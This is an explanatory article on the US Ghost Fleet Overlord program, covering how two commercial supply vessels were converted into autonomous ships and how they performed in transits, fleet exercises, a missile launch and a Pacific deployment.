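# Ghost Fleet Overlord: the Pentagon's program to turn commercial ships into autonomous vessels

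## How two commercial supply vessels were converted to sail themselves

Ghost Fleet Overlord was a US Department of Defense program that turned two commercial supply ships, Nomad and Ranger, into vessels that could sail long distances under software control. The department's Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which adapts existing technology to new military uses, ran the program with the US Navy until March 2022, when the Navy took over both ships. The Navy calls such craft unmanned surface vessels (USVs). However, around six people usually sailed on Nomad to watch its systems, make repairs and take control if necessary, according to The War Zone's *Navy ‘Ghost Fleet’ Drone Ship Is Being Auctioned Off*.

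SCO's director, Jay Dryer, said that what the office does best is "integrate mature technologies to accelerate service priorities" (Naval Sea Systems Command, *Strategic Capabilities Office transfers Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels to U.S. Navy*, 2022). The Navy was interested because its largest vessels were vulnerable. China and Russia had invested heavily in weapons that put aircraft carriers at risk, and the surface fleet wanted to spread out over a wide area to strain Chinese surveillance (Larter, *US Navy moves toward unleashing killer robot ships on the world’s oceans*, 2019).

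The Navy needed more ships to spread out its fleet, and it hoped to get some of them cheaply by leaving out the crew. Its planned Large Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV) was to add affordable strike and anti-ship capacity alongside crewed warships, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy Releases RFP for Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Conceptual Designs*. A medium class (MUSV) was to help distribute the force, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy Releases Request for Proposals for Medium Unmanned Surface Vehicle*. In *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)* (2025), the U.S. Navy also claims that the Overlord prototypes help commanders see further by putting sensors on more ships. SCO's two ships were test beds for both planned classes.

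NAVSEA dates the start of the work to 2018, while The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Adding Two More Large Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2021) traces it to at least 2017. Inside Defense reported that a Pentagon contracting office released SCO's draft request for proposals, titled *Overlord Program Phase I Demonstration Plan*, on September 22, 2017. Seapower's *SCO Plans for Overlord USV Transfer to Navy in January* (2021) also supports the earlier date, reporting that SCO's deputy director, Luis Molina, told reporters in mid-2021 that his office had worked with the Navy for four years. The draft allowed twelve months for the first phase, which ended in September 2019, so SCO and the Navy probably planned the work in 2017 and the contracted work probably began in 2018.

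### Two hulls from the offshore oil trade

Both ships were fast supply vessels, a type that carries workers and cargo to oil and gas platforms. Nomad began as the Riley Claire. Swiftships, a yard in Morgan City, Louisiana, started the hull without a buyer after finishing a run of Navy contracts, and Rodi Marine of Lafayette bought it to move into deepwater work, according to WorkBoat's *Back to Business*. The aluminum ship was 175 feet long, could carry 70 passengers and 10 crew, and had four 1,800-horsepower diesels driving four waterjets, according to a specification sheet in WorkBoat. On sea trials in June 2014 it reached 30.3 knots light and 24.0 knots fully laden, as Almeida reported in *Rodi Marine’s Newest Crewboats Get Waterjets* (2014).

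Ranger is somewhat larger, at 193 by 32 feet, and has five 2,000-horsepower diesel engines and waterjets. According to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*, the defense technology company Leidos developed it with Gulf Craft, a shipbuilder in Franklin, Louisiana. Leidos said in Seapower's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026) that it also supplied the ship's navigation software, the Leidos Autonomous Vessel Architecture.

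The second industry team is harder to identify. Molina told reporters that SCO does not normally name its contractors because it wants to keep their work from being stolen. Swiftships' *Unmanned Surface Vehicles Conversion* advertises the company's experience converting Riley Claire into Nomad but does not identify who wrote the software that steered the vessel.

The obvious reason to start with oilfield boats is the long open deck behind the wheelhouse. SCO wanted room for 80,000 pounds of payload, meaning mission equipment such as sensors or weapons, often in shipping containers. Riley Claire's deck measured 106 by 25 feet and could carry 200 long tons, more than five times that weight. Another reason, according to Molina, was that designers had made these support vessels robust and able to run with minimal crews. Riley Claire also had a dynamic positioning system, in which a computer controls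 the engines and thrusters to hold a ship in place beside a platform, so a computer could already operate its propulsion before the conversion.

Riley Claire fell short of the speed SCO wanted, and further short of the range. SCO hoped for 28 knots at full load, four more than the ship had reached, but told bidders it might accept an approximation. It also required a range of 4,500 nautical miles. The ship's owner expected it to burn about 250 gallons an hour at 30 knots, so the 6,700 gallons in its own tanks would last little more than a day. A converted ship would have to go slower and carry far more fuel, perhaps in the tanks that had held fuel for the rigs.

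### Seeing traffic and applying the rules

The ships first needed to be able to sense their surroundings. SCO required each ship to detect every vessel longer than 7 meters within six nautical miles, in all directions. It also required at least one sensor besides the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponder system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. AIS alone would miss any boat without a working transponder. Baird Maritime lists three radars of different bands, electro-optical and infrared sensors, satellite communications and radios among the additions to Ranger and its later sister ship Mariner. Software merges the sensor readings into a world model, a running estimate of what is nearby, where it is and how it is moving.

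The planning software uses that model and a digital chart. An operator marks waypoints, and the software plots a route around shallow water, buoys and, ideally, heavy weather. Engineers call this slow planning "deliberative." A faster "reactive" layer changes the route when another vessel comes near. The planner then outputs a course and a speed, which the ship's control system converts into engine and steering commands.

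The reactive layer must avoid contact and also follow the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS), because other mariners expect ships to do so. SCO concentrated on Rules 11 through 19, which cover overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters, priority between types of vessel, and conduct in fog. In a head-on meeting, two power-driven ships each turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid passing ahead of it.

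A crossing situation shows how much the software has to handle. Suppose an Overlord ship is heading north at 19 knots, the transit speed SCO wanted, and detects a freighter six nautical miles away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow, heading west at the same speed. The bearing to the freighter stays constant while the range shrinks, which means the ships are on course to collide in a little over 13 minutes. Because the freighter is to starboard, the Overlord ship must give way.

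If the Overlord ship waits until the range is four miles and then turns 10 degrees to starboard, it will clear the freighter by about a third of a mile, and the freighter's officers may not notice the turn. A 30-degree turn to starboard widens the gap to one mile and a 60-degree turn to two, and both take the ship safely behind the freighter's stern. A 30-degree turn to port also leaves a gap of one mile, but it takes the ship across the freighter's bow. A program that only maximized distance would rate the two 30-degree turns equally, but the rules favor the turn to starboard.

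If the freighter is on the port side, the duties reverse. The Overlord ship must hold its course and speed so that the freighter can predict its movements. It may act once the freighter is plainly failing to give way, and it must act once the freighter can no longer prevent the collision alone. Programmers have to define both moments numerically, though experienced officers judge them by eye. The software also has to recognize what kind of vessel it has detected, as well as where it is, because a power-driven ship generally yields to a boat engaged in fishing, whichever side it comes from.

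SCO was not entirely consistent about how much of this it expected. In one passage of the *Demonstration Plan*, it required compliance with Rules 11 to 19 "without compromise". In another, it set a much easier standard, asking for avoidance of fixed obstacles and "clearly visible power-driven vessels" and calling further compliance desirable.

### Machinery that nobody tends

A clogged fuel strainer can leave a ship adrift even if it is steering correctly. On a crewed vessel, an engineer changes strainers and filters, checks for leaks and restarts a generator that trips. Supply boats also make short trips, since a 250-mile run at 30 knots takes a little over eight hours and ends at a dock. SCO wanted 90 days of continuous operation without any human maintenance.

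Mechanical wear is a different kind of problem from navigation, and better radar does not help with it. A test team can stage a collision threat in an afternoon with a few hired boats because the threat develops over minutes, but wear accumulates over weeks, and there is no quick way to find out what will fail on day 60.

The program guards against breakdowns with spare capacity and controls that bring it into use. SCO asked for ships that could still make 20 knots after losing any single engine, gear or generator. Nomad's three generators could start themselves after a blackout, and start or stop as demand for power changed, according to an auction listing cited by The War Zone. Each of Mariner's engines has three oil filters instead of the usual one, and the Navy added a third generator to the original two, as Burgess reported in *Navy Ready to Christen New Overlord USV 'Mariner'* (2022).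 Swiftships lists automatic filter changes, valve control and power distribution among the functions it offers on such conversions. SCO also wanted software that could predict failures, and a way for a remote operator to reconfigure the machinery when the automation made a mistake.

SCO expected a ship to complete 70 percent of 30-day missions without degradation, a more modest target than 90 days suggests. If breakdowns arrive at a steady rate, a ship that just meets that target has only about a one-in-three chance of running 90 days without degradation (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). People still handled some tasks entirely. In 2022, for example, the Navy still put a crew aboard to refuel because it is "a complex operation", Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who headed the Navy's buying office for unmanned ships, said in Professional Mariner's *Gulf Craft-built crewboat joins Navy’s unmanned fleet*.

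### Who is in control

The last parts of the conversion connected the ship to remote supervisors. SCO specified radio links for when a controlling ship was in line of sight and satellite links for when it was not. The links had to be encrypted and resist jamming, with at least two separate paths to the operations center. A supervisor at a control station on shore or on another ship could monitor the vessel's condition, change its waypoints, steer it directly or authorize use of a payload. One person was supposed to be able to supervise a ship, and ideally several.

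SCO required three modes of operation. In manual mode, which SCO called "manned", someone aboard steers. In remotely piloted mode, a person elsewhere sets course and speed. In autonomous mode, the software steers and avoids traffic while people supervise, and a human must approve certain actions, above all the release of a weapon. If the communication links fail, the ship is meant to continue its mission but may be unable to take actions that need approval. Captain Pete Small, the Navy's program manager, called the level of control he wanted "supervised autonomy", according to Seapower. The term "autonomous mode" therefore doesn't specify how many people were watching or from where. On Mariner, a captain aboard can take over at once by pressing a red button on the bridge.

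SCO also asked for a "passive" setting for testing, in which the software shows its planned maneuvers on a screen while a human steers. Engineers could then compare the software's plans with the human's steering without giving the software control of the ship.

### The first test phase, and the second

For Phase I, SCO proposed eight scenarios of rising difficulty. In the first, a stationary ship had to detect buoys, boats and floating debris. Later ones were passages of more than 10 nautical miles, first in open water, then past as many as three vessels close to the ship's track, then as many as six, and finally in rougher seas with fog or rain. Evaluators were to count false detections, system faults, breaches of COLREGS and, throughout, human interventions. These measures were sensible, but the scenarios would not test how the ship responded to a vessel that failed to give way, because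 SCO specified that every other vessel in the staged encounters would obey the rules.

Phase I ended in September 2019. According to NAVSEA's *New Phase of Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Begins* (2019), the teams had completed more than 600 hours of autonomy testing, including several long transits in what the Navy called a complex navigational environment, and both ships complied with COLREGS during encounters in a final demonstration. This was real progress for two oilfield boats in about a year. But the announcement didn't describe the encounters or report the rate of human intervention or the number of rule breaches and faults, although SCO had planned to collect this information. The total is also weak evidence of endurance, because 600 hours is only 25 days. If it covers both ships, each averaged less than two weeks, spread over many outings.

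SCO had planned for up to four teams to compete in Phase I for two places in Phase II. Only two teams took part, and both went on to Phase II with the same ships.

Phase II, announced on October 1, 2019, shifted the focus from sailing safely to being useful to a fleet. The teams were to install government-supplied command-and-control systems and payloads, then take the ships through harder naval experiments until fiscal year 2021. SCO's draft had listed electronic warfare, anti-ship and strike payloads. It had also required open interfaces, so that one company's navigation software could work with another's mission software and, eventually, on another hull. This portability mattered for the LUSV and MUSV because they would not be converted oilfield boats. Navy personnel were also to take over control from the contractors' engineers. When the ships left the Gulf of Mexico for California in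 2020 and 2021, sailors from Surface Development Squadron One, the Navy's experimental unit in San Diego, monitored and controlled them from a center on shore.

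## The voyages from the Gulf Coast to California, 2020 and 2021

Ranger left Mobile, Alabama, on September 18, 2020, operated for a while in the Gulf of Mexico, passed through the Panama Canal and reached Port Hueneme, northwest of Los Angeles, on November 5, according to USNI News' *Pentagon ‘Ghost Fleet’ Ship Makes Record-Breaking Trip from Mobile to California*. Commander Josh Frey, a Pentagon spokesman, said in Marine Industry News' *Ghost Fleet ship transits Panama Canal* that the ship had covered more than 4,700 nautical miles, 97 percent of them in autonomous mode, a record for the program. Nomad followed in the spring of 2021 and covered 4,421 nautical miles, 98 percent of them in autonomous mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021).

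Both ships had people on board. Lopez (2021) reported in *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz* that Ranger carried a crew. Molina, SCO's deputy director, told reporters that Nomad had a skeleton crew for safety reasons, according to Military Times' *US Navy, Pentagon to test large unmanned ships in operationally relevant scenarios* (2021).

Both ships also went through the Panama Canal in manual mode. Seapower reported that canal regulations required the skeleton crews to navigate there. On ordinary ships, a canal pilot comes aboard and takes over for the crossing, according to *“Ghost” and Space Fleets in the Canal* (2021) in the canal's magazine, El Faro del Canal. Military Times called Ranger's crossing the first by an unmanned ship through the canal's locks. But because a crew was steering, the locks were the least autonomous part of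 the trip, and the ocean passages on either side were the real test of the ships' autonomy.

Official releases date Ranger's transit to October 2020, although the voyage began in September and ended in November. The ship probably crossed the canal in October. Nomad's dates are less complete. Mccurdy (2021) reported in *Navy's experimental drone ship passes through Panama Canal* that web cameras showed it at the Miraflores locks, the last before the Pacific, on the night of May 18, 2021. It arrived in California on May 29, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Navy Is Trying to Build a Ghost Fleet* (2021). The Pentagon announced the voyage on June 7, but ship spotters had already found Nomad on MarineTraffic, a public ship-tracking website.

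At 10 knots, Ranger could have covered its 4,700 miles in less than 20 days, so it probably spent more than half of its 48-day voyage stopped or moving slowly. Nomad took about 11 days to travel the little under 3,000 nautical miles from Miraflores to California. It averaged 11 or 12 knots, including any stops, well below the 19 knots SCO had wanted for transits. Both voyages were about as long as the 4,500-mile range SCO had required, but neither official account mentions whether the ships refueled on the way.

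Molina said the main purpose of both trips was to show that the ships could "reliably operate at sea for a significant amount of time". He described them as steps in a series of increasingly demanding events. Nomad's voyage also tested whether the government's command and communications equipment worked with the contractor's navigation software and the ship's machinery. This was the central task of Phase II, and a long passage can expose faults that don't appear in a day near port. The program was also moving its ships from the Gulf Coast to San Diego, as The Maritime Executive's *Second Long-Range Test for U.S. Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2021) noted, so they had to make the journey anyway.

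### The watch in San Diego

Ranger's voyage also tested sailors ashore. Shortly before the ship sailed, Captain Hank Adams, commander of Surface Development Squadron One, said in USNI News' *USV, UUV Squadrons Testing Out Concepts Ahead of Delivery of Their Vehicles* (2020) that his sailors would keep a 24-hour watch from an Unmanned Operations Center in San Diego for the whole transit. He believed it was the first such center on shore that fleet sailors had staffed.

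The watch consisted of junior officers trained in ship handling and the collision regulations, along with senior enlisted sailors. They were to sit next to the developers who wrote the supervisory control software. Nobody had done this job before, so Adams's squadron wrote a qualification standard for it and Adams signed standing orders. He wanted to find out what information the screens should show, how many people the watch needed and whether their training had been right. He expected little cultural resistance, because for young sailors it was "just another screen". He was more concerned that they understand how one failure leads to another.

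The center's sailors supervised the ships more than they steered them. Captain Small, the Navy's program manager, said they could "change missions in situ", meaning while the ship was at sea. A remote crew also helped Ranger when necessary, according to RallyPoint's *US Navy's huge uncrewed robot ship has journeyed through Panama Canal* (2020). In July 2021, after both voyages, Military Times reported that SCO's experts were teaching the sailors to monitor the ships and to plan missions with other fleet operators nearby. So the sailors were still learning remote command while they were in charge of it during the voyages.

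The voyages do not fit neatly into either of the Navy's categories, a human "in the loop" or a human "on the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021), the Navy uses "in the loop" to mean continuous or nearly continuous observation or control by an operator. "On the loop" means that the vessel controls itself much of the time and a person steps in occasionally, prompted by the vessel or by something they see in the data. Ranger and Nomad mostly steered themselves, which suggests "on the loop", but people kept watch around the clock, which is close to the continuous observation that the Navy calls "in the loop".

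Supervising the ships remotely depends on the link between ship and shore. Defense.info's *Ghost Fleet Progress* (2020) quotes Admiral Mike Gilday, then Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, as saying after Ranger's voyage that such vessels are "useless unless we can command and control them" precisely and reliably. The voyages showed that people on watch in San Diego could supervise a ship thousands of miles away in peacetime. An enemy would try to jam the link, and neither official account describes a test under jamming.

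### What 97 and 98 percent measure

The crews steered the ships through the entire Panama Canal, which is 80 kilometers (about 43 nautical miles) long.

| Nautical miles | Ranger, 2020 | Nomad, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole voyage | over 4,700 | 4,421 |
| Outside autonomous mode | about 141 (3%) | about 88 (2%) |
| Panama Canal | 43 | 43 |
| Remainder | about 98 | about 45 |

The canal therefore accounts for about half of Nomad's non-autonomous miles and less than a third of Ranger's. Lopez called the canal passage "one of the few times" that Ranger's crew guided the ship, so the crew must also have guided it elsewhere, most likely in harbors. Mobile, for example, lies at the head of a bay about 30 miles long, and steering the ship by hand from there to the Gulf would account for much of the remainder. Some of those miles may also have been remotely piloted.

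The rise from 97 percent for Ranger to 98 percent for Nomad does not establish progress, because both figures are rounded. Ranger's true figure could be anywhere between 96.5 and 97.5 percent, so it covered between about 118 and 165 miles non-autonomously. With the same allowance for rounding, Nomad covered between about 66 and 111. The gap could be as small as seven miles, which a longer harbor channel would be enough to explain.

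The accounts also differ on whether the percentages are shares of distance or of time. Frey and the Navy's release used miles. Lopez wrote that Ranger moved autonomously about 97 percent "of the time", and Janes likewise gave Nomad's 98 percent as a share of time. The two measures give different results because ships go slowly in the places where people steer them. At 11 or 12 knots, Nomad would have needed about 16 days to cover 4,421 miles, and 2 percent of 16 days is less than eight hours. A canal crossing usually takes eight to ten hours, which would have left no time for people to steer in harbors. Nomad's figure is therefore probably a share of distance, as the Navy reported it, and its share of time was probably a point or two lower.

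Neither measure shows how often people intervened. If the crew took over for ten minutes to avoid a fishing boat, the ship would travel two miles at 12 knots, less than 0.05 percent of the voyage. The 45 miles that Nomad covered outside the canal without using autonomous mode could include more than 20 such interventions, or none. If a sailor in San Diego saw a hazard ahead and sent the ship a new waypoint, the software would still be steering, so the miles would presumably still count as autonomous.

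A count of interventions, with the reason for each, would be much more useful, but the official accounts of the two voyages don't include one. SCO had planned to collect such a count in Phase I. The Navy later reported that safety personnel on board disabled the Overlord ships 13 times during tests in the Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*.

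They also leave out how much traffic the ships met. Distance is a poor measure of collision avoidance, since a ship can cross a hundred miles of open ocean without having to give way to another vessel. Molina listed both open-ocean navigation and open-ocean collision avoidance among the things the program needed to learn. The approaches to ports and the canal are far more crowded, and people were most likely to be steering there. The voyages are therefore good evidence that the software could hold a route for thousands of miles, but weaker evidence of how it handled difficult encounters.

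The ships also had no required score to reach, so 90 percent could be called a success as well as 97 percent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the Navy's plans and test strategies for its unmanned vessels. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) found no criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready for the next phase. Navy officials replied that it was too early to set any.

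### Breakdowns, repairs and the case for a crew

Gilday told USNI News that Ranger had few reliability problems on its way to California, with "a couple of small casualties", the Navy's term for equipment failures. He said the aim was a highly reliable prototype that the Navy could then build in numbers.

Gilday's account is encouraging but hard to compare with SCO's 70 percent goal for 30-day missions. A ship that just meets that goal has a fault that degrades its mission about once every 84 days on average. Two such faults in Ranger's 48 days would be more than expected, although such a ship would still have at least two in about one of every nine 48-day runs. The failures Gilday called "small" may not have degraded the mission at all. He also didn't say what failed or, more importantly, whether someone on board fixed it. By July 2021, SCO and the Navy were preparing to check recent improvements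 to the autonomy controls and the machinery at sea, so the ships evidently still needed work.

Repairs were one of Congress's main worries. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers doubted that the Navy could learn enough about untended machinery from prototypes at sea before it started buying ships in bulk. They insisted on testing on land as well. In April 2021, between the two voyages, Rear Admiral Casey Moton said the Navy was buying representative equipment for its medium vessel, which it would run on land without preventive or corrective maintenance. This is a better test of how long machinery can run untended than a voyage with a crew, because if someone changes a filter on the fifth day, nobody learns whether the engine would have run until the fifteenth without the change.

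Molina gave safety as the reason for keeping people on board. A software error on a ship almost 60 meters long can kill people on a smaller boat, and in 2020 the software had been used on few long voyages. Lopez gave the Pentagon's other reason, describing optionally manned ships as a "stepping stone" that lets sailors get used to autonomous operations more easily than a fully autonomous ship would. The Congressional Research Service thought the planned LUSV might also be better described as "optionally or lightly manned", at least in its early years.

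Starting with crews aboard seems sensible, because it allowed experimental ships to go through busy waters and a canal that required manual navigation years before anyone could have justified sending them without crews. A voyage with a crew, though, cannot directly show how the ship would have performed without one. A detailed log of every repair the crew made and every time they took control would provide much of that evidence, but the Pentagon's public accounts of the two voyages don't include one.

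## The ships in fleet exercises and a missile launch

### Dawn Blitz, December 2020

Ranger joined Dawn Blitz, a Navy and Marine Corps exercise, about a month after it reached California. It was the first Overlord ship to work with fleet units. Ranger covered about 950 nautical miles and spent more than 130 hours in autonomous mode, which Lopez put at about 98 percent of its time under way.

During Dawn Blitz, Ranger did more than travel from one place to another. It also practiced station keeping (holding a set position) and loitering (staying in an area until needed). Its average speed of just over 7 knots fits that kind of work. A ship that carries sensors or missiles for a fleet would spend much of its time this way, so the exercise was closer to the intended use than the long ocean passages were.

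Lopez also reported that Ranger complied with COLREGS, but didn't say how many encounters or interventions there were, which fleet units took part, or who controlled the ship. The exercise is decent evidence that the software could manage basic maneuvers near other naval units for several days. Like the voyages, it provides little evidence of how the software would handle difficult encounters.

### A missile from a shipping container

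On September 3, 2021, the Defense Department posted a short video of Ranger launching an SM-6 missile while under way, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel* (2021). But the launch is believed to have taken place in late 2020, most likely on the Point Mugu range near Port Hueneme, according to Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*. If so, Ranger fired the missile within two months of arriving in California.

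The launcher sat on the aft deck in what looked like an ordinary shipping container. Its four launch cells swung upright, and one fired a missile. Two cells appeared to be uncovered, but it was unclear how many missiles were inside, according to Naval News' *What Future Armament and Role Options for the U.S. Navy’s LUSV?* (2021). The SM-6 can hit aircraft, cruise missiles, ships and land targets, and intercept ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, according to The War Zone's *Video of Ghost Fleet Ship Firing an SM-6 Missile*.

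A destroyer normally carries everything it needs for such a shot: a radar to find the target, a combat system to work out the firing data, officers to make the decision, and the missile. An unmanned ship serving as a remote magazine carries only the missile and its launcher. Another ship, an aircraft or a satellite finds and tracks the target. A person on a crewed ship decides to fire, and the order and targeting data travel to the unmanned ship over a communications link. The missile then flies toward the target and homes in on it with its own radar seeker.

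With this arrangement, the launching ship doesn't need an expensive radar, and the fleet can put more missiles at sea without building more destroyers. The Navy calls such a ship an "adjunct magazine". Ranger's launcher was small compared with what the Navy wanted next. Each LUSV could have 16 to 32 missile tubes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Rear Admiral Moton, who still headed the Navy's buying office for unmanned ships, told a Surface Navy Association symposium in early 2023 that the LUSV would "engage on remote" as Aegis destroyers already do, except that the person deciding whether to engage would be "sitting on a platform other than the USV". He called the plan fully compliant with the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy keen on containerized payloads to maintain flexibility*.

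The Navy's budget documents for fiscal year 2024 applied the same restriction to armed prototypes. Warrior Maven's *Navy May Add Armed Robotic Mobile Fire Base Floating Attack Drone* quotes the documents as ruling out any engagement "without the deliberate action of a remote, off-hull human operator". The software could steer an armed ship into position, but it couldn't carry out the whole sequence from detecting a target to attacking it.

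Moton added that he thought the Navy had demonstrated this "very publicly" with the SM-6 launch. The public evidence is weaker than that suggests. The video shows that a containerized launcher can work on the deck of a converted supply boat, and Scott reported that the targeting data came from a third party. But the Pentagon's post didn't identify that third party or say who authorized the shot or from where. It also didn't say whether anyone aboard Ranger prepared the launcher, or whether the missile hit anything.

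The Navy disclosed more about a missile launch from a crewed ship than about Ranger's. During an exercise in April 2021, the destroyer John Finn fired an SM-6 that hit a target barge, and an admiral briefed reporters on the exercise a week after it began, according to The War Zone's *Navy SM-6 Missile Successfully Hit A Target Barge* (2021). The Navy may have had good reasons for secrecy about Ranger's launch, but without a published result, nobody outside the program can tell how much of the chain it tested.

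A person elsewhere must authorize each shot, so an enemy can keep the ship from firing just by jamming the communications link. The Navy has ruled out letting the software fire on its own when the link fails.

### RIMPAC 2022

The next large test was Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational exercise held around Hawaii every two years. Nomad and Ranger took part in the summer of 2022, a few months after SCO handed them to the Navy. Two smaller prototypes, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, also took part. The Navy's and Pentagon's research agencies had designed them from the start to sail without crews.

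The Unmanned Operations Center in San Diego controlled the two Overlord ships, while each of the smaller vessels worked with a destroyer, according to Defense Daily (2022). Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One, a new unit under Surface Development Squadron One, handled much of the day-to-day work, but the Navy's program office was still primarily responsible for operating and maintaining the ships, according to NAVSEA's *Capable, Adaptive, Partners* (2022).

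Of the two smaller vessels, Seahawk towed a sonar array to hunt for submarines alongside the destroyer Fitzgerald, and Sea Hunter carried electronic warfare equipment alongside the William P. Lawrence, according to C4ISRNET's *US Navy injects first-of-kind unmanned experiments into multinational exercise* (2022). Both sailed with no one aboard except near port, but each had a chase boat carrying a ship's master and a chief engineer who could board the vessel in an emergency. C4ISRNET reported only that Nomad and Ranger patrolled under control from California, and gave no crew numbers.

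Vice Admiral Michael Boyle, who commanded the exercise, said the four vessels carried payloads for anti-submarine warfare, surveillance and communications, according to *Unmanned Systems Make Splash*. He didn't say which ship carried which, so it is hard to tell what Nomad and Ranger contributed to the fleet beyond practice for the people controlling them.

The exercise included a useful unplanned test when a destroyer had to leave and the operations center in San Diego took control of the unmanned vessel paired with it. Brian Fitzpatrick, a manager in the program office, told C4ISRNET that the transfer took "a few flips on a screen". The Navy had practiced such transfers before, but this one was necessary and happened in front of the fleet. It involved one of the smaller vessels, though the Navy's drones shared the same control software.

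Moton later said the vessels had covered 15,000 nautical miles in autonomous mode and carried out more than 700 missions during RIMPAC, an average of about 21 miles per mission. He acknowledged that some missions amounted to going from one point to another without colliding with anything. Counts of missions attempted and missions failed would have been more informative.

Running four ships together also strained the support staff. Fitzpatrick told Defense Daily that a whole engineering staff had looked after one vessel in earlier tests, but many of the same people now had to look after four. Staffing affects the economics of the idea because a ship without a crew saves little labor if it needs a large team ashore. The Navy did not try assigning several unmanned ships to one destroyer, but planned to do so later.

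Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, told C4ISRNET that pairing one medium vessel with one destroyer was a good first experiment but not the best long-term use. He thought commanders would have more options if unmanned ships worked independently under a regional or local commander. The Navy put more weight on teaming crewed and unmanned ships. Shea Thompson, who commanded Surface Development Squadron One, said that war games and analysis had found that this "yields the highest return on investment", according to the U.S. Navy's *USVDIV One Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2024). The two views are compatible for a prototype, since a ship that still needs frequent help is not ready to operate far from other vessels.

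### To Japan and Australia

The longest test was Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, a five-month deployment across the Pacific. Ranger left Southern California on August 7, 2023, with Sea Hunter, Seahawk and Mariner, a newer Overlord ship that the Navy had ordered. When the deployment ended on January 15, 2024, the four had sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). They averaged about 11,700 nautical miles each, well over twice the length of Ranger's voyage from the Gulf Coast.

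The ships stayed at sea for 25 to 50 days at a time, about as long as traditional warships do, according to Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the division that operated them (Breaking Defense, *Navy tests ‘tactical’ employment of unmanned ships in months-long exercise*, 2024). They relied partly on resupply at sea. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Cadre of advanced Navy robo-ships transit the Pacific* (2023) shows Ranger replenishing from the supply ship Charles Drew on September 16.

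Ranger and Mariner reached Yokosuka on September 18, the first visit to Japan by any of the Navy's unmanned surface vessels, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One Makes Its First Port Visit in Yokosuka* (2023). On the way, they had helped the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson's strike group watch the surrounding sea. They arrived in Sydney in late October, then joined Autonomous Warrior, an Australian exercise in Jervis Bay with more than 300 people. The American and Australian navies worked there on passing control of unmanned vessels to each other, according to Monford's *USVDIV-1 Participates Alongside RAN in Autonomous Warrior 2023* (2023). The officer running the exercise said it had advanced this work, but Monford did not say how many transfers they tried or how long each took.

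*Navy brings unmanned vessels to Japan to bolster fleet integration* (Defense News, 2023) reported that a master mariner stood watch around the clock on the bridges of Ranger and Mariner to monitor the software, and that people always took control when the ships entered or left port. It also reported that the ships were not sailing under special protocols or extra safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the constant watch, which is a considerable safety measure even if the ships followed the same procedures at home. Sea Hunter and Seahawk had no running water or toilets, and Daley said nobody was aboard them outside port approaches.

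The Pacific was harder to plan for than the waters off California. At home the division could postpone a test in bad weather, but once the ships were crossing the ocean in typhoon season, they had to keep going. Daley's staff routed them with help from the military's typhoon warning center, which crewed warships also use. The staff also moved control between Port Hueneme, nearby warships and shore sites in the region, and varied the number of operators and ships per console.

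Daley said the ships could sense activity above, on and below the water, improve targeting and help crewed ships fire from farther away. He said a group of three destroyers could split into three groups, each with one destroyer and some unmanned ships, and cover three to five times as much water. The deployment produced little public evidence for that estimate, because Daley declined to describe the payloads and the Navy published no results for them.

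### Counting the interventions

The Navy published figures on how the ships handled encounters at sea, which were missing for the voyages to California. Captain Scot Searles, who had succeeded Small as program manager, reported at least 183 encounters in which COLREGS applied. The software handled over 80 percent of them as expected. About half of the rest were "questionable", meaning that the ship obeyed the rules but in a way other mariners wouldn't have predicted. The other 14, about 8 percent of the total, were "inappropriate", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* (2024).

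In one case, a vessel emerged from a blind spot where an antenna was blocked, and the ship's master thought the software reacted too slowly. In another, rough seas pushed the ship onto a heading where its sensors picked up more and more false contacts, so it kept dodging vessels that weren't there. Heavy rain could make a wave or a cloud look solid. Searles said the Navy was developing two optical systems to help, along with AI to tell false contacts from real obstacles.

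People also intervened 157 times during the deployment:

| Reason for the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Communications and computing faults, or human convenience | 109 |
| Sensing and perception | 17 |
| Machinery and electrical systems | 11 |
| Maneuvering decisions | 9 |
| Weather and other factors | 11 |

Searles considered only the 48 interventions in the last four rows to be "of concern". DefenseScoop reported his estimate that one occurred about every 42 hours, which implies about 2,000 hours of operation. However, *NAVSEA's Unmanned Maritime Systems update* (Valenti, 2024) reported one intervention of any kind every 28 hours, which implies about 4,400 hours. The larger total is plausible for all four ships because it implies an average speed of between 10 and 11 knots. The smaller total may cover only Ranger and Mariner, which had people aboard at sea. Depending on which total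 is right, the ships needed an intervention "of concern" every two to four days.

That is well short of a month without help, let alone the 90 days SCO had wanted. The ships may still be getting better. Searles said they were, and that in fair weather the autonomy software needed intervention only about once every 12 days. He also said the Navy's prototypes had sailed nearly 10,000 hours under autonomous control in two years without a collision, real or simulated. Some of the credit belongs to the mariners on watch, who could step in before a mistake became an accident.

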